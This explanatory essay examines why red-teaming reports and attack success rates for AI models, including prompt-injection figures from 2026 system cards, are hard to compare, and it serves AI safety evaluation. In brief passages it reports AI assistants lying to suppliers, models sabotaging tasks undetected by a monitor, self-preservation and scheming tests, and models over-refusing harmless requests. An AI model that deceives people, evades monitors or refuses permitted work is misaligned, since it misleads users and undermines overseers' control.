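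Giving every model the same list doesn't remove the problem. A model that refuses everything scores 0% on any list, while one that answers harmless questions and refuses dangerous ones looks worse the more harmless questions the list contains. The builder could buy the less useful assistant even though it is no safer.

The list also has to suit the product. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a bank's chatbot, which testers should ask about banking and finance. They warn against comparing different applications by success rate alone.

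Comparisons between kinds of harm are especially doubtful. If a model fails on 40% of requests about crime and 20% of those about hate speech, the crime requests may simply be harder for it to handle safely. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to setting a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate's test in another. The comparison would make sense if testers drew both sets of requests from real conversations, because the rates would then reflect how often the model fails on each subject in actual use.

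### How a judge can separate two equal systems

The last source of error is the judge. It can miss real successes, and it can count harmless responses as successes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. With one try per goal, the rate that testers should expect to observe is:

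E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

ASR is the attack success rate, and E is its expected value, the average over many repetitions of the test. The first term covers attacks that really succeeded, and the second covers those that failed.

Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show how two equally safe systems can get very different scores. In their example, attacks on both systems succeed half the time, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the responses from each, but it makes different mistakes on the two systems. The error rates in the table are the only ones that fit this example.

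| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability (α) | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes the judge recognises (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks the judge counts as successes (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

The calculation is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 for system A and 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 for system B. Running more attacks would not remove this gap of 14 percentage points. Reporting the judge's accuracy for each system would not reveal the problem, because the accuracy is the same for both.

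If testers know both error rates, they can work backwards to the true probability:

α = (ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5 for system B. To find the error rates, people have to check a sample of the judge's decisions separately for each system. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, jailbreak studies rarely do this.

The judges used to score attacks do treat models differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that both of their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful behaviour, but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same study, the choice of judge changed which of two models looked more vulnerable. A rule-based judge put the attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT put it at 64% and 36%.

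A judge's errors can also raise the measured success rate of one type of attack more than another. Attacks that add meaningless characters to a request may make the model write nonsense, and some judges count nonsense as a success. Huang and colleagues had to remove responses that contained only a placeholder because their judge had marked them as harmful.

These errors matter most when real successes are rare. If attacks succeed 1% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes but counts 2% of the failures as successes, the expected reported rate is 2.9%. More than two-thirds of the reported successes would be mistakes. Repeated tries make the problem worse if one counted response is enough for a request to count as a success. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model that gives 392 responses to each request will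 get an attack success rate of about 98%.

### Recommendations and an exemption

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers first write down what they want to measure, including the goals, the conditions and the definition of success. Testers should then state which probability each rate estimates, and choose probabilities that would support the conclusion they hope to draw. They should also check that complying with each request would be harmful. Finally, they should report how well the judge performs on each model and type of attack, and correct the rates if its errors differ between them.

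This list leaves out using the same procedure for every model, because that is neither sufficient nor necessary for a fair comparison. Running the same benchmark on two models is not a fair comparison if a developer has trained the newer one on the questions. A company that tests a product in Canada needs different requests in English and French, but it can still compare the results if it uses one definition of harm for both.

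These requirements don't apply to red teaming that only looks for examples. One message falsely telling a supplier that someone's father has died is enough to prove that the payments assistant can lie, and nobody needs a rate to act on it. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that this kind of red teaming can reveal unknown risks without measuring anything. Their requirements apply when the developer turns the discovery into a test, finds that the assistant lies about 14 in 100 late bills, and wants to know whether a rival assistant lies less often.

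Their evidence that comparisons "often" fail comes from well-known studies they chose, and they do not count how many other studies have the same faults. They ran their own experiments on Llama 2 models, which were old by 2026, but this matters little for the main argument because the arithmetic of repeated tries and judge errors is the same for any model.

A buyer who has to choose an assistant can often draw a conclusion even if no two published rates fully meet these requirements, by working out whether each mismatch would raise or lower the rate. For example, if one assistant has the lower rate even though its attackers had more tries, the extra tries can't explain its lower rate.

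### Rates that developers published in 2026

Prompt injection (hidden instructions) can have very different success rates against the same model. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave a rate of 0% for one coding test, even after 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% over 200 attempts. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

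The attack success rate against the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 also rose with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred on a benchmark from Gray Swan.

Comparing companies was even harder. VentureBeat listed what four developers had published by late May 2026. Anthropic tested four kinds of use and showed how the attack success rate rose with more attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on its connectors, which link a model to other services. Meta used a public set of 97 tasks, and Google published no prompt-injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

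By September, Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported results from Gray Swan's newer benchmark for hidden instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that an attacker has a 2.0% chance of success within 15 attempts. OpenAI reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, also within 15 attempts. Taken at face value, these rates would make Astra about four times as vulnerable.

That conclusion can be checked against results for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which both companies also tested. Anthropic reports 20.0% for Sol, and OpenAI reports 27.0%. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from two rounds of Gray Swan's contests, while Anthropic used 1,130 from a set of 28 scenarios. Because both companies tested the same model, the choice of model can't explain the difference of 7 percentage points. The attacks in OpenAI's set may have been harder to resist, or the companies may have set up Sol differently.

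OpenAI has also published results for Sol from its own tests, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red writes the attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports them. Together, the three sources give five success rates for one model.

| Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol | What the attackers did | How the testers counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
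| About 0.05% | Typed instructions directly into the chat | Average over attacks | TechRepublic |
| 3.1% | Hid instructions in other material (1,130 attacks) | One attempt | Anthropic |
| 3.77% | Hid instructions in other material (OpenAI's own test) | Average over attacks | TechRepublic |
| 20.0% | Hid instructions in other material (1,130 attacks) | Any success within 15 attempts | Anthropic |
| 27.0% | Hid instructions in other material (1,810 attacks) | Any success within 15 attempts | OpenAI |

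The highest rate is more than 500 times the lowest. All five could be accurate, because they estimate different probabilities.

Readers can't convert one of these rates into another with the formula for repeated tries. If every attempt on Sol had the same 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, but Anthropic reports 20.0%. This is probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so many of the extra attempts are made on scenarios where Sol almost never fails.

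How a company presents its results can also change how large an improvement looks. OpenAI reports that, on its own test of hidden instructions, Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks and Astra resisted 99.79%, which looks like a small gain on an already good score. Expressed as an attack success rate, the same result is a fall from 3.77% to 0.21%, or about one-eighteenth as many successful attacks.

Even within one table, the ranking of two models can depend on how successes are counted. In a coding test with extra safeguards, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With the models' extended reasoning switched on, the attacker succeeded in 0.09% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.18% against Opus 5, which favours Sonnet 5. But it succeeded at least once in five scenarios against Sonnet 5 and in only four against Opus 5. A difference of one scenario could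 easily be chance, so the safest conclusion is that the two models were about equally hard to attack.

The most trustworthy comparisons in these system cards are between models that faced the same attacks. Anthropic reports attack success rates of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for Sol, using the same 1,130 attacks and the same number of attempts. It tested its own models without additional safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would have helped Sol, so they can't explain why Opus 5 did better. Sol's rate after a single attempt (3.1%) was also higher than Opus 5's after 15 (2.0%), even though extra attempts can only raise the rate.

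Anthropic includes Gemini 3.1 Pro in its results but warns that its rates are not directly comparable with those of the other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a target in the contest that supplied the attacks, so the benchmark was bound to contain attacks that suited it. Rates may also be hard to compare for models whose developers helped Gray Swan build the benchmark, as Anthropic did, because a developer that knows the scenarios could prepare its model for them. The results would be more convincing if each developer stated whether it had trained its models on earlier rounds of these attacks.

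OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol also uses one set of attacks, and the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% is large. But OpenAI says it tested Astra with safeguards on and does not say whether it did the same for Sol, so some of the improvement may come from the safeguards rather than the model. In its section on challenging prompts, OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare new scores with those in earlier system cards, because its policies, test data and judges change over time.

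The comparison between Opus 5 and Astra is less certain because its mismatches bias it in opposite directions. Astra had the advantage of safeguards, but it may have faced harder attacks. Sol's rate was about a quarter lower on Anthropic's set than on OpenAI's. If the same were true of Astra, its rate on Anthropic's set would be about 6.3%, still three times that of Opus 5, but Astra might not respond to the change as Sol did. Opus 5 probably resists these attacks better, but the figures don't show by how much. Gray Swan could settle the question by running Opus 5 and Astra against all 1,810 attacks, once with safeguards and once without.

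## Why do different red teams report different things?

Two outside red teams have tested the builder's payments assistant and written up their findings. One team lists nine problems, mostly lies to suppliers, while the other lists 14, mostly ways for a thief to redirect money. Only two problems appear on both lists.

Some of this difference could be chance. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models searched a piece of software for security flaws twice. GLM-5.3 found 127 confirmed flaws in the first run and 115 in the second. Of the 160 different flaws it found in total, 82 (51%) appeared in both runs. Across the models, this overlap ranged from 35% to 83%.

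The builder's two teams agreed on only 2 of 21 problems. Chance alone probably doesn't explain so small an overlap, though ordinary software is a rough guide to AI red teaming. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, red-teaming results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attacks they run and which tools the model can use.

### The charge of "security theater"

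*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers, and found no agreement on what red teaming was for, who should do it or what to report. The organisers published examples of harmful behaviour from only half of the exercises. All six exercises revealed problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model.

Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk came close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. But they did not dismiss the method, since in every exercise it had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

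Feffer and colleagues also separated "consentive" risks, which everyone accepts are dangerous in any context (such as a model leaking private information), from "dissentive" risks, whose definition or seriousness people dispute (such as hate speech). Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. The researchers thought this was the wrong balance, partly because efforts to prevent dissentive risks had led models to refuse harmless requests, such as how to buy a can of Coke.

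The boundary is less clear than they suggest. They count phishing material as unacceptable in any situation, but a company may want fake phishing emails to train its staff. The distinction still helps explain why reports differ. Two teams that see the assistant leak a password will probably both report it, but they may not both report a crude joke.

Part of the survey is now out of date. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to tell the AI Office how they tested a model, and some system cards describe outside testers' work in detail. The reporting of instructions is still weak. In 2026, Feffer and a partly different group reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that some reports included the full instructions, while others mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions.

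### Testers, time and pay

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) compares the subjects of conversations from three red-teaming exercises and of real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. Anthropic's exercise used crowdworkers with very open instructions, and the one at DEF CON used conference attendees. Google DeepMind gave the 225 testers in its exercise, also called STAR, much more specific instructions. The table shows how much of each sample fell under five of the paper's 20 themes.

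| Theme | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Gender and race bias | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Personal and financial data, celebrities | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Image analysis and software | Almost 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 13.5% |

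The exercises used different models and instructions, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference came from the testers. But users often complained about subjects that all three red teams had barely touched. Many of those complaints may be about answers that were useless rather than dangerous, though the builder would want to know about bad business advice too.

Time also affects what testers find. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024, crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some repeatedly produced the same kind of harm because it was easy. Two other exercises lasted six or seven months before release, and subject specialists generally explored risks in more detail.

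None of the six exercises gave a crowd both open instructions and plenty of time, so the crowd's narrower findings could reflect a lack of time rather than a lack of expertise.

Pay can also push testers towards problems that are quick to find. Suppose a tester earns $10 for each problem and needs five minutes to provoke a rude reply, but three hours to find a faulty payment. Rude replies would earn her $120 an hour and faulty payments a little over $3. Weidinger and colleagues avoided this incentive by paying testers for their time.

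### Instructions and scope

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the instructions matter. The researchers took instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only "physical harm", the next specified loss of life, and the most detailed named a particular poison.

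This produced 45 sets of instructions. One attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each set and used them against five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

Among these three harms and five target models, the choice of harm affected attack success almost as much as the choice of model. Switching to a different harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, while switching to a different model changed them by about 1.31. If attacks normally succeed 17% of the time, those factors would raise the rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively.

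More detailed instructions sometimes made attacks less successful. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only physical harm, but about 5% of the time when they specified loss of life or the poison, because the more explicit attacks triggered refusals.

Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7% with them, 14.4% without) and less often when they included definitions of harm (15.1% with them, 18.7% without). These two results are less certain because they come from comparing five original texts that also differed in other ways. The main patterns also appeared when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker or the target.

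Feffer and colleagues conclude that the design of a red-teaming exercise largely determines what it covers. Their experiment supports only part of this claim, because it measured how often attacks succeeded rather than how many new kinds of harm they revealed. It also used programs as attackers, whereas a curious person might depart from the instructions.

The scope of a red-teaming exercise limits what participants can explore. In autumn 2024, the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran an exercise on three language models with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and 457 people enrolled. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser make mistakes, and a film guide reveal spoilers. Finding that the film guide leaked users' addresses would have been more serious than finding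 a spoiler, but looking for such leaks was not one of the tasks.

AI red teams and cyber red teams can also find different flaws because they are assigned different parts of a system to test. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, in which no cyber paper described a team exploiting an AI component and no AI paper reported scanning the system or exploiting its ordinary software. For this reason, Majumdar and colleagues recommend mixed teams in which technical staff look for flaws in the model, policy experts look for conflicts with regulations, and specialists in the product's field judge what would happen in practice.

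### Disagreement about harm and severity

Even people who read the same conversation may disagree about whether an attack worked. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, measured this for Anthropic's exercise with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two raters each count half of all attacks as successful. They would agree on about 50% of attacks by guessing. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is:

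(70% − 50%) ÷ (100% − 50%) = 0.4

Ganguli and colleagues found "poor to fair agreement on what constitutes a successful attack". On the kappa scale, which measures agreement between raters, 1 means complete agreement and researchers usually describe 0.4 as fair.

STAR treats disagreement as useful information. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations and added a rating. The researchers kept all three ratings, so a reader can see whether a low score means that nobody was worried or that one person was very worried.

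Raters' backgrounds also affect what red teams report. Medical professionals judged medical conversations, and members of a demographic group normally judged attacks aimed at that group. Weidinger and colleagues report that this matching made the ratings more sensitive. Members of a group may recognise insults that outsiders miss, but they may also set a lower threshold for harm, and it isn't possible to tell from the ratings alone how much each contributes to the increased sensitivity.

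Someone has to decide whose threshold to use, a question Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) raise in *Red Teaming in the Public Interest*, based on 26 interviews and observations at three public events. Using automated judges doesn't avoid the question. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automated judges on identical responses and found that the choice of judge could change which model looked more robust.

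Red teams can also rate the same finding differently because they use different severity scales. Suppose the builder's first team rates harm by how strongly the affected people would object, and the second rates it by the money lost. The first team might rate the message about the dead father "high" and the second might rate it "low".

### Findings that nobody publishes

In October 2024, about 40 testers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia. They found 139 new ways around safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Four developers had submitted models or applications, and the testers worked in two teams that used the same six categories of risk.

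This was a good opportunity to measure how often two red teams find the same problems. But *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes the design without giving that figure, and the full report never came out. The Decoder relays reports that the reasons were political. One participant, in a 2025 blog post called *unofficial publication*, confirms that the testers wrote a report that nobody published, and hints at a political reason by pointing to the date, January 2025, when the US government changed hands.

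Developers and testers also hold back individual findings that could help attackers. These are often the most dangerous findings, so a published list can look milder than the full one.

### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and compared the results with those of its own models. They published their reports on the same day. Anthropic's report is *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), and OpenAI's has almost the same title (OpenAI, 2025).

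| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | The same six |
| Access to the other company's models | Public API, with some outside filters relaxed | Public API, with some outside filters relaxed |
| Claude's extended reasoning | Off in the main automated search | On in most tests |
| Main subjects | Help with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, sabotage | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, false statements, scheming |

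Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on each other's models differ largely because the companies looked for different things. Anthropic's researchers found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with clearly harmful requests, while o3 did as well as Claude or better on most tests. OpenAI found that Claude was good at resisting attempts to override a developer's instructions but was worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests for false statements, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions.

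Even where the subject was the same, the set-up could favour one company's models. Anthropic ran many of its tests through text-only software it had built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all conversations, often by saying they would use a tool and then stopping. A model that can't operate a tool may look safer than it is, because it may fail at harmful tasks for the same reason it fails at useful ones.

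Access to models' reasoning also affected the results. In one Anthropic test, a model had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without a monitoring model detecting the harmful one. Claude models succeeded at the sabotage much more often than OpenAI's models. But Anthropic's software discarded a model's hidden reasoning between turns, which may have hurt o3 and o4-mini most because they reason at every turn. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to how well the models could work under those conditions. They also had to leave out every test that required reading a model's hidden reasoning.

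OpenAI's tests had a different bias. For one test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that human red teamers had developed by attacking particular OpenAI models. Claude did well, but red teamers who had spent the same time attacking Claude might have found other weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges this. It also reports that in one jailbreak test Claude did as well as o3 once the automatic judge's mistakes were removed.

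Anthropic also used a second automated searcher, so in effect two red teams tested the same models. The first worked from 250 prepared situations and held long conversations. The second got only a general instruction to look for concerning behaviour and tried many short conversations. o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 on the first searcher's misuse tests, but no better than either Claude model with the second. The searchers also ran on different models, so it isn't clear which difference between them explains the results.

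The way researchers total their findings can also change which categories rank highest. For the second search, Anthropic had Claude score each harmful response from 0 to 10, then added up the scores in each category. A category with ten responses scored 2 would therefore rank above one with two responses scored 9.

Both companies warned readers against exact comparisons. The exercise is better evidence that a model can behave in a certain way than that it does so more often than a rival model.

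### What government institutes can hold constant

A government institute has no model of its own to favour, and it can run the same test on several companies' models. After the joint exercise, OpenAI wrote that shared testing software would make such work easier, and named the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, as bodies that could help.

Testing models equally is still difficult. In the July 2026 tests in which AISI's agents attacked real people, Mythos 5 had 43 runs, while the other six models averaged about 13 each. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs, and the runs are independent, 43 runs would miss the problem about 1% of the time and 13 runs about 25% of the time. Mythos 5 may have stood out partly because AISI ran it more times, but that alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 17 actions to 2.

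CAISI, part of NIST, has helped analyse the results of a red-teaming competition with Gray Swan. NIST values such contests because they show what determined attackers can do against models that already resist well-known attacks. It also lists how attacks carry over from one model to another as an open problem. Until researchers understand this better, an institute that uses the same attacks on every model may be harder on whichever model the attackers practised on. Letting attackers adapt to each model is fairer, but the institute then has to make sure they work equally hard on all of them.

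### Should red teams follow one protocol?

Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt the formal rules and repeatable procedures of cyber red teams. STAR shows how far this can go. A program wrote each tester's instructions by combining elements such as the rule to break, how aggressive to be and the group to target. Weidinger and colleagues, who developed STAR, argue that people with open instructions drift towards familiar or easy weaknesses. Their own testers' conversations were spread more evenly.

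But the STAR conversations were spread over an area that the organisers had chosen. Of the 3,976 in the comparison, only 7 were mainly about personal or financial data, and none were mainly about software or image analysis. Even a protocol that makes testers search a known area thoroughly can't direct them to an area that its designers have overlooked.

Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly argue that benchmarks measure harms people already understand. Microsoft's red team therefore explores a model's unfamiliar abilities before building tests for them. Sinha and colleagues report that other critics fear cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on AI red teaming while the technology is changing so quickly.

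Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether that is through the AI or the ordinary software. That is a good reason to test the whole system, but a less persuasive defence of fixed procedures, because some harms involve no attacker, as when the payments assistant lies to a supplier.

A more promising compromise is to standardise the report without restricting what testers may try. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues proposed that every report cover at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and what other tests the model had been through. The 2026 study adds the testers' instructions to this list. If publishing them would help attackers, the organisers can describe their main features, such as their length, the harms they name and whether they give examples.

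Scoring a red team's findings is riskier than describing them, because a score can discourage testers from looking for some kinds of problem. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes six measures for automated searches, including the number of confirmed problems per unit of time, the number of threat categories covered, and how far each finding differs from known attacks. Testers rewarded for problems per hour would have a reason to collect easy ones. A coverage score based on six categories would give no credit for discovering a seventh.

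Even from a perfect report, the builder could not learn what each team would have found in the other's place. The two teams could learn more by exchanging lists and trying to reproduce each other's findings. If the security specialists can reproduce the seven problems that only the first team reported, they probably hadn't looked for them. If they can't, the teams may have tested different versions of the assistant or disagree about what counts as a lie.
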